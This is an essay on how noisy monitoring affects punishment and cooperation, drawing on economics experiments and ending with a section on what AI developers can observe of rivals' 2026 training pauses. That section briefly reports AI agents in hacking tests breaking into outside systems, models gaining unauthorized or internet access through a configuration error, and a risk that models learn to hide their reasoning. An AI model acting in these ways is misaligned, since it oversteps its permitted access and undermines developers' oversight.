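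The evidence for the U shape is stronger on its right-hand side. Under noise, groups earned significantly more with severe punishment than with standard punishment (p = 0.033). The drop in earnings from no punishment to standard punishment was significant in a regression but not in a rank test of group averages (p = 0.319). A longer game would probably not have changed these results, since earnings with standard punishment had stabilized by the second half.

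Standard punishment was too weak to deter free riding. Members who appeared as free riders lost at most 6.7 points a round on average, less than the 10 points that a free rider saves. Under severe punishment they lost 10. But severe punishment also exposes contributors to large accidental losses. Someone who contributes in all 50 rounds can expect to be wrongly recorded as a free rider in five of them. If both partners impose the maximum punishment in one of those rounds, the contributor loses 60 points, twice what a member earns in a round of full cooperation.

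Punishment also affected free riders and contributors in opposite ways. In regression estimates for noisy groups, each point of standard punishment raised a free rider's chance of contributing in the next round by about 2 percentage points and lowered a contributor's by about 10. The reduction was only about 2 percentage points if the contributor had just received a false record, perhaps because the contributor could see the reason for the punishment. Per point, punishment discouraged contributions most when it hit members with good records. Economists call it antisocial punishment when players punish someone who has contributed at least as much as they have.

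### Punishing in spite of doubt

In *Punishment despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) varied how accurately players saw each other's behavior and found that they were very willing to punish even when they knew their evidence was poor. Much of the additional punishment hit the wrong people, and under noise the option to punish could leave groups worse off. However, their games were fairly short, and in short games punishment often fails to leave groups better off even when players see each other's behavior accurately.

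In a later experiment, *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017) found more hesitation to punish. Students in Hangzhou played in groups of five, and each had 20 points to keep or contribute. Contributing them paid every member 8 points, so a free rider gained 12. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 point and the target 4. In the noisy conditions, every report had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, so free riders could also be reported as contributors.

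Without noise, free riders received an average of 3.0 punishment points and contributors 0.2. Free riders therefore lost 11.2 points more to punishment than contributors did, which almost cancelled the gain of 12 from free riding. With noise, free riders received 2.1 punishment points and contributors 0.4, and the difference in losses fell to 6.8. False reports explain part of the decline, but players also punished apparent free riders less, at least in the early rounds. Markussen and colleagues attribute this to scruples about punishing an innocent person. Yet noise makes harsher punishment necessary to deter free riding. With errors of 10 percent in both directions, an apparent free rider has to lose 15 points more than an apparent contributor, rather than the 12 needed without noise.

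The Sydney and Hangzhou experiments thus gave conflicting results on whether doubt makes people punish suspects more or less. In Sydney, apparent free riders received more standard punishment with noise than without, but that difference could be due to chance. In both places, peer punishment under noise was too weak to deter free riding and still fell on many contributors.

People do seem to weigh the quality of evidence, though not always what is at stake. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, studied a game in which players could take from others and a third party decided whether to punish. The quality of the evidence affected how often third parties punished, but the size of the sanction and the harm done did not. Potential takers also responded to the probability of punishment but not to its size. This last finding seems to conflict with the Sydney result, where more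 severe punishment raised contributions, although the players there chose how much to punish.

Group members may also be unsure how much a person could have given. In a 2010 experiment by Gary Bornstein and Ori Weisel, players saw each other's exact contributions but were unsure how much money each had started with, so a small contribution could have come from a free rider or from someone with little to give. Ambrus and Greiner report that this uncertainty also reduced the benefits of punishment.

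### Voting on whom to punish

Requiring several people to agree on a punishment might filter out spiteful or hasty ones. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, tested this with 480 students in groups of five over 20 rounds. Each player had 50 points, and each contribution paid every member 15, so each player earned 75 points if all five contributed.

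Under individual punishment, any member could pay 5 points to take 15 from another. Under majority voting, a member lost 60 points if at least three of the other four voted to punish that member, and each of the four then paid 5. Under dictator punishment, the computer picked one of the four at random and applied that person's decision on behalf of all four. False records worked as in the earlier experiment.

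| Punishment | Contribution, accurate records | Contribution, false records possible | Net earnings, accurate records | Net earnings, false records possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 23.33 | 18.78 | 53.72 | 50.92 |
| Majority vote | 36.75 | 27.58 | 65.18 | 57.97 |
| Dictator | 27.57 | 21.03 | 49.61 | 45.93 |

With false records, groups that voted on punishment earned 7 points a round more than groups with individual punishment (p = 0.003). Players with individual punishment earned barely more than the 50 points they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished, and players with dictator punishment earned less than 50. False records also lowered voting groups' earnings by about 7 points. The experiment included no groups without punishment, so it cannot show how much better voting is than not punishing.

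Voting helped by blocking antisocial punishment. Members whose record showed a contribution lost an average of 2.1 points a round under individual punishment but only 0.2 under voting. Apparent free riders lost about the same under both, 8.4 and 8.6 points.

Voting did little for contributors whom the record wrongly showed as free riders. The averages that Ambrus and Greiner report imply that such a contributor lost about 15 points under individual punishment and 18 under voting. This is more than the average apparent free rider lost, probably because contributors tend to belong to cooperative groups, whose members are more willing to punish. All four voters had seen the same false record, so consulting more of them added no evidence.

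Votes would filter out false alarms much better if every member received a separate signal. If each of the four has an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm, at least three of them see a bad signal about a contributor only 0.4 percent of the time. If each also has a 90 percent chance of detecting a free rider, at least three do so 95 percent of the time. Members who talk to each other or rely on the same informant lose this advantage.

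The benefit of voting may also depend on groups staying together. Ambrus and Greiner cite an experiment by Van Miltenburg and colleagues in which players saw each other's contributions without error but changed partners after every round. In that experiment, voting produced less cooperation than individual punishment.

### Paying for better evidence

Another remedy is to check before punishing. Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2019), in *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?*, gave 240 students in Hamburg the chance to do so. The students played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each could contribute up to 20 points, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each member. The figure a player saw for another's contribution was correct half the time and a random number otherwise. Before each round, a player could pay one fee to raise the accuracy to 75 percent, or two fees to raise it to 100 percent.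 The fee was 0.2 points in some groups and 1 point in others.

More accurate signals make it less expensive to deter free riding. By Nicklisch and colleagues' formula, someone who appears to have contributed nothing must receive 4 punishment points if signals are always right, but 8.4 if they are right half the time. Enforcing full contributions from one selfish player then costs an expected 2.1 points a round in mistaken punishment at 50 percent accuracy, 0.7 at 75 percent and nothing at 100 percent. Raising accuracy from 50 to 75 percent therefore saves 1.4 points, while raising it from 75 to 100 percent saves 0.7. If each improvement costs 1 point, a player who cares only about deterring one selfish player at the lowest cost should buy only the first.

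Nearly all players bought either full accuracy or none, at both prices, which suggests that they wanted to avoid punishing the wrong person and not just to save on punishment. Full cooperation yields 12 points a round more than no cooperation, and the gain in the table is the share of those points that players kept after paying for monitoring and punishment.

| Fee per improvement | Others see who pays | Improvements bought, out of 2 | Contribution, out of 20 | Gain kept |
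|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | No | 1.04 | 14.73 | 39% |
| 0.2 points | Yes | 1.18 | 15.30 | 49% |
| 1 point | No | 0.62 | 12.72 | 9% |
| 1 point | Yes | 0.47 | 9.35 | 17% |

In any given round, 45 percent of the players who had paid for better information punished someone, compared with 14 percent of those who had not. Most of this punishment was aimed at low contributors, but when the fee was high, informed players also punished high contributors fairly often.

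Groups in which everyone always bought full accuracy kept about 44 percentage points more of the possible gain than groups that never bought any. Monitoring may not have caused the difference, since people who contributed more also monitored more. The experiment also had no groups without the option to pay for accuracy, so it couldn't measure the effect of having that option.

Monitoring creates a free-rider problem of its own. Those who paid for information tended to earn less than the rest of their group, partly because they also did most of the punishing. When payments were visible, players contributed more if they saw that others were monitoring, and groups punished non-monitors more than monitors. But visibility did not reliably increase monitoring, and when the fee was high, players monitored less with visible payments than without.

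### Punishing everyone for a shortfall

Some groups can measure their total output exactly without knowing who contributed. Duell and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in an experiment, reported in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*. Players saw the exact total but only noisy signals of individual contributions, and they could commit to punishing the whole group if cooperation fell short of a target.

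An exact total prevents false alarms about the group, but contributors are still punished when someone else free rides. In the three-player game above, suppose everyone loses 11 points whenever fewer than three members contribute. If the other two contribute, a player who keeps the 20 points gains 10 and loses 11, so contributing is better, and no one is punished when all three do. But if one member refuses anyway, the other two cannot prevent the punishment, and each does better by keeping the 20 points too, so a single refusal can end all contributions.

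### Leaving punishment to an authority

Groups can also hand punishment to an authority. In the Hangzhou experiment, the authority was a computer that fined every apparent free rider 16 points. Each member paid a fixed fee of 3 points per round for it. After trying both systems, groups voted four times on whether to use the authority or punish each other. The table shows how often they chose the authority and how much players earned per round under each system. With full cooperation and no punishment or fees, each player would have earned 40 points per round.

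| Where errors occurred | Votes won by the authority | Earnings, peer punishment | Earnings, authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | About 50% | 33.9 | 34.8 |
| Peer punishment only | Over 90% | 25.3 | 35.7 |
| Authority only | About 30% | 33.4 | 32.1 |
| Both | About 70% | 27.9 | 30.5 |

Markussen and colleagues put the average loss from errors at about 20 percent under peer punishment and 12 percent under the authority. The authority imposed fines without hesitation, and they were just large enough to deter free riding despite the errors. A free rider could expect to pay 12.8 points more in fines than a contributor, but gained only 12 points by free riding. At error rates above 12.5 percent, the same fine would have been too small.

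Markussen and colleagues found that errors in peer punishment made groups more likely to choose the authority, even after controlling for earlier earnings. They suggest that people would rather suffer a mistake by an impersonal system than by a fellow member, and would rather not make such mistakes themselves. The shift toward the authority when both systems had errors, from about 50 to 70 percent, was not statistically significant over the four votes together. But in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let players move between groups with different rules and similarly found that central punishment was more popular when players could not observe contributions well.

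Modeling an authority as a computer that applies a fixed rule makes authorities look better than they are. The randomly chosen dictators in Sydney had similar power but no rule to follow, and their groups earned the least.

### Punishing the innocent or missing the guilty

In theory, punishing a contributor weakens deterrence as much as failing to punish a free rider. If an authority fines a free rider with probability d and a contributor with probability f, free riding raises a member's expected payment by (d − f) times the fine. Fining one more contributor in ten reduces d − f by as much as missing one more free rider in ten. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) describes the same prediction for criminal courts.

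Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2016), in *Judicial error and cooperation*, studied a public goods game in which an authority sometimes punished contributors and sometimes failed to punish free riders. The two errors reduced cooperation equally. When players could choose which error to prevent, they preferred to prevent the punishment of contributors.

That preference makes sense even if the two errors do equal harm to deterrence. With the Hangzhou fine of 16 points and a 10 percent false alarm rate, a contributor loses 1.6 points a round on average. An authority that misses 10 percent of free riders but never accuses anyone falsely deters just as well, and contributors lose nothing. The same follows from the formula for the loss from false alarms in repeated games. That loss shrinks to zero as false alarms disappear, however many defections go undetected, as long as the players can still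 make the punishment strong enough.

The finding that the two errors affect cooperation equally is less secure. It comes from a game with automatic fines, and the prediction it supports assumes that people care only about average earnings. False alarms make contributing risky, whereas missed free riders make free riding risky, so false alarms should discourage cooperation more among people who dislike risk. For punishment by peers, the Sydney experiments included only false alarms and the Hangzhou experiment always combined both errors, so neither can be used to compare their effects.

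Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, tested whether punishment can sustain cooperation when it sometimes fails to take effect. The 96 students in the Nottingham experiment saw each other's contributions perfectly, but their punishments took effect with a probability of 100, 80 or 20 percent, depending on the group. Punishment was still a deterrent at 80 percent, but at 20 percent it could not sustain high contributions, even though players assigned harsher punishments to low contributors.

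The rules of his game explain why harsher punishment was not enough. A free rider among three full contributors earned 44 points, 12 more than by contributing. Punishment could at most reduce those earnings to zero, so a 20 percent chance of punishment meant an expected loss of at most 8.8 points. At 80 percent, a 15-point penalty was enough to offset the gain.

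## Defection hidden behind noise, and the exploitation of lenient partners

Deterrence fails when punishment rarely takes effect. It also fails when a player can predict which defections a partner will overlook. Every lenient strategy overlooks some defections to allow for accidents, so a player can escape punishment by making a deliberate defection look accidental.

### Defecting every other round

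Without errors, tit-for-two-tats never retaliates against a player who alternates between defection and cooperation. With the Harvard payoffs, the alternating player earns 8 and 6 points in turn, an average of 7 instead of the 6 from joint cooperation. The partner earns −2 and 6, an average of 2.

Errors give the partner some protection, because an accidental defection in one of the alternator's cooperative rounds falls next to a deliberate one. At an error rate of 1/8, tit-for-two-tats therefore retaliates in about 11 percent of rounds. The table gives the expected points for a whole game at that error rate, with δ = 7/8.

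| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Alternator against tit-for-two-tats | Tit-for-two-tats against itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 18.4 | 13.8 |
| 2.5 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
| 4 | 44.4 | 41.5 |

A few alternators in a population of tit-for-two-tats players would thus earn more than everyone else at every ratio, as Fudenberg and colleagues also found in their simulations. At the highest ratio the alternator gains only 7 percent, but its partner's expected earnings fall from 41.5 points to 17.4.

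The alternator does much worse against stricter partners. Without errors, it averages 3 points a round against tit-for-tat and, in a long game, −1 against grim. Against a generous tit-for-tat player who forgives a third of defections, it averages about 4.3, because that player still retaliates against the other two-thirds.

Noise can even make a lenient strategy harder to exploit. If two players use grim-2 and nobody makes errors, either can open with a defection at no risk and expect 50 points instead of 48. At an error rate of 1/8, the same defection lowers the expected total from 34.1 points to 32.9, because an accidental defection by either player in the next round then ends cooperation for good. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that grim-2 is an equilibrium at the highest ratio for error rates between about 3 and 28 percent. But this protection lowers the scores of honest pairs, since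 two tit-for-two-tats players would expect 41.5 points instead of 34.1.

### What the Harvard subjects tried

After the sessions, Fudenberg and colleagues invited subjects to describe their strategies. At least ten subjects in the noisy games said they had hidden defections among cooperative moves or had built up trust to abuse it later. One cooperated for two or three rounds before defecting so that the defection would look more like an accident. Another defected about every fourth round and then went back to cooperating, so that the partner would blame the computer. A third tried to "lull them into thinking you were playing fairly".

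The candidate strategies included seven exploitive ones. At an error rate of 1/8, the share of one of these, suspicious tit-for-tat, was significantly above zero only at the lowest ratio, where cooperation was not an equilibrium. The other six were the alternator, a false cooperator (which cooperates once and then always defects), and four strategies that open with a defection before following a lenient rule. At the same error rate, these six had a combined estimated share of 2 to 6 percent, depending on the ratio, and none had an individual share significantly above zero. They did not become more common with noise. At the highest ratio, their combined share was 10 percent without errors, 7 percent at an error rate of 1/16 and 3 percent at 1/8.

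These estimates probably miss some hidden defection. Several subjects described cooperating most of the time with an occasional planned defection, but the list of strategies did not include this. Someone who defects every fourth round makes the same move as tit-for-two-tats about three-quarters of the time, so the method would probably count that player as a lenient cooperator who makes mistakes.

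Exploitation also paid very little. Against the mix of strategies subjects used, the best exploitive strategy would have earned more per game than the best cooperative strategy in use, by 0.51 points at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, 0.15 at 2.5 and 0.06 at 4. At 30 points to the dollar, the largest gain is worth less than 2 cents. Subjects also could not know in advance which partners were lenient, and defecting to find out could start a run of retaliation. Fudenberg and colleagues add that opening with a defection may not fit people's intuitions about how to cooperate, and that subjects had too little experience to discover such small gains.

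Kindness is a less likely explanation, because Fudenberg and colleagues report that subjects who gave more to a stranger cooperated no more than others at the three higher ratios. The Harvard subjects might therefore stop holding back if exploitation became more profitable or easier to learn.

### Selfishness that chance or ignorance could explain

Other experiments isolate the effect of deniability in dictator games, where one person divides money and the recipient has no say. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), a dictator could take $6 and leave the recipient $1, or choose $5 for each, according to *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the experiment. Most dictators who decided alone chose the equal division. Dictators were much more likely to be selfish in another treatment, where the recipient got the bad outcome only if two dictators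 both chose selfishly, so neither was solely to blame.

Dana and colleagues also let people leave the consequences of their choice uncertain, either to themselves or to the person affected, and again found significantly less generosity. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the test of willful ignorance, in which participants could avoid learning how their choice affected the other person's payoff. They used a double-blind procedure so the experimenters could not link choices to individuals. Participants still chose ignorance and behaved less fairly.

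In these treatments, people could hide behind another dictator or their own ignorance. Ockenfels and Werner (2012) let participants hide behind chance in *‘Hiding behind a small cake’ in a newspaper dictator game*. They recruited 853 people through a German newspaper's website. The amount to divide was €1,000 or €3,000, with equal probability, and each participant decided how much to give in each case. Some knew the recipient would later learn the amount, while others knew the recipient would see only the gift. The researchers paid one randomly chosen pair.

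In an experiment by Ockenfels and Werner, a dictator with €3,000 could give €500 and let the recipient believe it was half of €1,000. When recipients would not learn how much the dictator had, 33 of 432 participants gave exactly €500 out of €3,000, compared with 11 of 421 when recipients would learn it (p < 0.001). Average gifts out of €3,000 were almost the same, at €1,219 and €1,238. Deniability therefore changed the behavior of about 5 percent of participants, with little change among the very selfish or the very generous. The recipients could not punish anyone, so these participants were presumably protecting their image or avoiding guilt. In earlier games that Ockenfels and Werner describe, recipients could reject an offer, and many proposers disguised low offers in the same way, which also protected them from rejection.

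Deniability can also soften the injured side's response. *Denying the Obvious* reports three survey experiments in which Americans read about a fictional attack by Iran or Qatar on US commercial ships. All respondents saw evidence that the attacker was responsible, but they were less eager to escalate if the attacker denied responsibility than if it claimed responsibility. Even an unconvincing denial could have this effect, partly because it reduced the insult and let the attacker save face.

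Evidence from repeated games is less direct. Subjects in Nottingham who defected deliberately often claimed to have cooperated. At Harvard, fewer subjects opened with cooperation when noise hid their intentions than when their partners could see those intentions. Some of this difference may come from players who hoped to pass off defections as accidents, but some may come from players who feared retaliation for genuine accidents. A cleaner test would compare how often subjects choose to defect after several rounds of joint cooperation, with and without noise.

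### How long a careful cheat stays hidden

A player who suspects hidden defection can check how often bad signals occur. Suppose each signal is wrong 10 percent of the time. A partner who always cooperates then produces bad signals in 10 percent of rounds. A partner who secretly defects in a fifth of rounds, chosen at random, produces them in 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 26 percent.

Each bad signal is 2.6 times as likely to come from this cheat as from an honest partner, and each good signal is 0.74/0.90, or 0.82, times as likely. To combine the evidence, the player multiplies these ratios, or adds their logarithms. If the partner is cheating, the average gain per round is

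0.26 × ln(0.26/0.10) + 0.74 × ln(0.74/0.90) ≈ 0.104

Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total log-likelihood ratio of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 29 rounds on average to reach. By then the cheat has defected about six times. At Harvard payoffs, the cheat has gained 12 points and the partner has lost 46. With a continuation probability δ of 7/8, only about 2 percent of games last that long.

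The table repeats the calculation for other cheats. In the third and fourth columns, the player knows what rate of cheating to look for. In the last column, the player always looks for a partner who defects in a fifth of rounds.

| Rounds with deliberate defection | Bad signals | Rounds until evidence is 20 to 1 | Defections by then | Rounds needed if looking for one in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
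| 5% | 14% | 374 | 19 | Usually never |
| 10% | 18% | 102 | 10 | 260 |
| 20% | 26% | 29 | 6 | 29 |
| 50% | 50% | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 100% | 90% | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Halving the rate of cheating more than triples the time to detection, so a player who cheats less often gets away with more defections in total. But that player gains less and does less damage per round. A player who keeps count of a partner's apparent defections cannot eliminate cheating but can hold it to a low rate.

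The count also protects honest partners. However long the game lasts, an honest partner has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever producing evidence that favors guilt by 20 to 1. If only one partner in 20 cheats in this way, such evidence makes guilt about as likely as innocence, not 20 times as likely.

### Judging a record instead of a signal

In 1985, the economist Roy Radner studied rules based on long records, using a model in which an employer sees a worker's results but not the worker's effort. Under a review strategy, the employer ignores individual bad results and judges the total at the end of a fixed period. A new review then begins, after a penalty phase if the worker failed. If the players are very patient, reviews can be so long that honest workers hardly ever fail.

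Suppose a review covers 50 rounds, and a player who gets ten or more bad signals fails it. With the error rate above, an honest player fails 2.5 percent of reviews, and a player who defects in a fifth of rounds fails 87 percent. Over the same 50 rounds, tit-for-two-tats has a 36 percent chance of retaliating at least once against an honest partner.

However, a player who can see the record has a new reason to cheat near the end of a review. After 45 rounds, an honest player has a 53 percent chance of having at most four bad signals. A player with that record will pass even if the last five signals are all bad, and can gain 10 points at Harvard payoffs by defecting in all five rounds. A player who reaches ten bad signals early is certain to fail and has nothing to lose by defecting until the review ends. Keeping the record secret or ending reviews at random would make both kinds of defection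 harder to plan.

A running score avoids a fixed end date. Suppose a player adds 5 points for each bad signal about the partner, subtracts 1 for each good one, never lets the score fall below zero, and retaliates when it reaches 15. One bad signal has no consequences if five good ones follow. If all signals are correct, a partner who always defects reaches 15 in the third round, and one who alternates between defection and cooperation reaches it in the seventh. If 10 percent of signals are wrong, a partner who defects in a fifth of rounds reaches 15 after about 22 rounds on average, and one who always cooperates after about 246.

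Without the limit at zero, a partner could build up credit through years of good behavior and then use it to offset later defections. The weights also matter. Sum2, the score that some New York subjects appeared to use, counts good and bad signals equally. If the signals are correct, a partner who alternates between cooperation and defection, starting with cooperation, can exploit it indefinitely because the score moves between 1 and 0 and never becomes negative.

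People may not keep such counts unless told to. Fudenberg and colleagues tested nine strategies that stop cooperating once a partner's rate of defection passes a threshold, and for each one, the estimated share of subjects using it was not significantly above zero. But at the highest benefit-to-cost ratio, the nine together accounted for an estimated 17 percent of subjects, so some may have kept a rough count.

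Of the forms of leniency considered here that rarely punish honest partners, tolerating isolated bad signals while keeping a running count of them is the hardest to exploit. Generous tit-for-tat also makes cheating unprofitable, but with g = 1/3 it retaliates after two-thirds of false alarms.

Even a running score can be exploited. Suppose both players can see the score and both defect for two rounds after an alarm, so that each loses 12 points. In a long game, this makes defecting in a fifth of rounds unprofitable. But a player who defects only when the score is at zero can still gain by cheating about once every nine or ten rounds, compared with every second round under tit-for-two-tats. To deter that as well, each player would have to lose about 60 points per alarm, or ten rounds of mutual defection, and honest pairs would lose the same amount after every false alarm.

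## What AI developers can see of a rival's pause

A player can keep a running count of a partner's defections only if it knows what qualifies as a defection and receives a signal about every round. AI developers often lack both. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work several times, and outsiders learned of some of these pauses only after they had ended.

### The pauses of 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during similar tests. OpenAI described its response in two posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic gave its account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

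Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The latest one affects pretraining, the earlier and more expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data.

| Developer and start | What stopped | How long | What continued | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month | Testing and repair of existing tasks | August 31 |
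| OpenAI, after the July incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Some research, under tighter controls | August 18 |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Smaller training runs | August 18 (restart: September 1) |
| Anthropic, summer | Reinforcement learning on higher-risk tasks | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Apparently, lower-risk tasks | August 31 |
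| OpenAI, September 20 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Tests of its own defenses | Within about a week (restart: October 23) |
| Anthropic, November | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, product releases | October 26 |

OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training on October 1. But OpenAI did not announce this until October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For 22 days, twice the length of the pause, anyone relying on the company's statements would have thought the pause was still under way.

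Anthropic mentioned its pretraining delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay would run from November to January, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by then, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The delay was still in effect in early December.

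In each case, the company decided what to stop and when it had done enough to start again. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The post still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is therefore better evidence than the essay, because a company that had delayed nothing could have published the essay at little risk.

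### What each kind of evidence can show

A rival can look beyond statements, but each kind of evidence can mislead it in both directions.

| Evidence | How a developer that is pausing can look guilty | How a developer that is secretly training can look innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | It announces a narrow pause and others expect a broad one | It announces a pause and says nothing when the pause ends |
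| Release dates | It releases models that it trained before the pause | It trains a new model and delays the release |
| Outside evaluators | They report rapid progress that came from earlier work | It keeps some training runs or records from them |
| Staff | Engineers hired for safety work look like an expansion | Few employees know about the run, or those who know keep quiet |
| Chip purchases | Chips that it ordered long ago arrive during the pause | It trains on chips that it already has |
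| Data-center power | Serving customers and testing safeguards use as much power as training did | It moves computers from other work to training, so total use stays level |

Release dates are especially poor evidence about a short pause. Anthropic released new models on November 9, in the month when it would otherwise have begun pretraining its next model. A developer can release finished models whether or not it is training their successor, so the detection rate and the false alarm probability are nearly equal, and no punishment based on release dates can deter cheating.

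Power use has a similar weakness as a signal, because safety work also takes a lot of computing. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. A data center that stopped drawing power would be strong evidence of a full halt, but neither company has paused in that way. Chip orders are even less informative. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at about $800 billion, and a six-week delay would hardly show in a total that large.

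Outside evaluators can see more. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to techtrenches.dev, METR estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this finding with Amodei's calls for a slowdown. The estimate is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's pauses took place, because a company can pause its riskiest training for some weeks and still make faster progress over the year. A suspicious rival might nevertheless conclude from it that the pauses were a pretense.

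Evaluators also depend on what the company lets them see and publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that companies have not given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. METR and the safety group Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

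Rivals might also learn from a developer's staff that it has broken its pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post expected an employee to speak out if Anthropic used its announcement as cover for racing ahead. This is plausible for pretraining, which is hard to hide from the people who run it, but less plausible for a small reinforcement learning run. Silence from employees is also weak evidence that a company is complying, since they could just as easily be staying quiet out of loyalty.

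### Slips, misreadings and disagreements about the rules

Some errors would be action noise. Managers may order a halt, but a team may miss the instruction or an automated job may restart. Neither company's posts report an accidental breach of a pause, but both companies have failed to carry out their own rules in other ways. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. It works hard to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. A developer may discover such a mistake long after a rival has reacted to it. Until then, unlike the Harvard subjects, the developer cannot recognize the retaliation as a response to its own mistake.

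Other errors are observation noise, as some press reports show. The pretraining delay that Anthropic disclosed on October 26 had not yet begun, if Amodei's dates are right, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training for more than a month, as if the pause were over. Gizmodo made the opposite mistake in September, reporting that Anthropic had not specified when it would lift its pause on outside cybersecurity tests, although Anthropic wrote in the same post that these tests had resumed.

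A third difficulty is that developers may disagree about what counts as a pause. This problem doesn't arise in the laboratory games, whose rules define cooperation. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal that it had temporarily paused some advanced training, but if the April freeze counts as a pause, Anthropic stopped first. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pretraining delay was a pause. Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one group of models and be about to move on to their later training, as it would have done anyway. Even a rival that could inspect every computer would have to guess what Anthropic had originally planned.

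Such a disagreement does more damage than noise of the same frequency because it recurs every round. Tit-for-two-tats tolerates random errors because two in a row are rare. But if A thinks the pause allows small training runs and B does not, B sees defections in rounds 1 and 2 and retaliates from round 3 on. The running score that triggers retaliation at 15 points would delay this by only one round. Contrition cannot help, since A believes it has kept the agreement and sees the retaliation as unprovoked. Better monitoring would only make B more certain that A had defected.

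### Promises that depend on rivals

Misread signals could also affect written safety policies that depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

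The clause concerns releases, not training, so OpenAI would need to judge the quality of a rival's safeguards. Suppose a rival's model is reported to have attacked real companies. OpenAI might infer that the rival released it without adequate safeguards. But the attack may have come from a version that testers were deliberately running without the usual safeguards, as in Anthropic's July incidents. If OpenAI then lowered its requirements, the rival would see a real reduction in safety and might respond in kind, much as two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating after an accidental defection.

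The conditions attached to the clause make this less likely. The duty to confirm the facts works like leniency, because one alarming report is not enough to justify an adjustment. The duty to announce an adjustment makes OpenAI's suspicion public, so the accused developer can correct it. However, OpenAI would still judge its own evidence, and the clause sets no standard of proof.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, rolled back the company's earlier promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change was that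 the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

Under this policy, a rival can weaken Anthropic's reason for pausing just by seeming close behind, even if it has done nothing wrong. An inflated rumor about a competitor's new model could have that effect, as could a false report that a competitor had secretly resumed training. Such misjudgments matter most in a close race, and Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Misjudging a rival's progress by two months could therefore decide whether Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

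Anthropic delayed pretraining in November anyway, which suggests that these clauses are an incomplete guide to what companies do. They mark when a company no longer considers itself bound, but it can still choose to hold back after that.

### Why noise could do more harm than in the laboratory

Laboratory subjects played for small gains and could respond at once. The formula for the loss from false alarms shows how much this matters. Let g again be the gain from cheating once, relative to the value of one round of joint cooperation, and suppose an alarm sounds 90 percent of the time when a player cheats and 10 percent of the time when no one does. If g is 5/14, as in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment, punishment can deter cheating even if the game lasts only 1.5 rounds on average, and false alarms wipe out 4 or 5 percent of the benefits of cooperation. If g is 4, the game has to last at least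 11 rounds on average, and false alarms wipe out half the benefits. If g is 8 or more, no punishment of this kind works.

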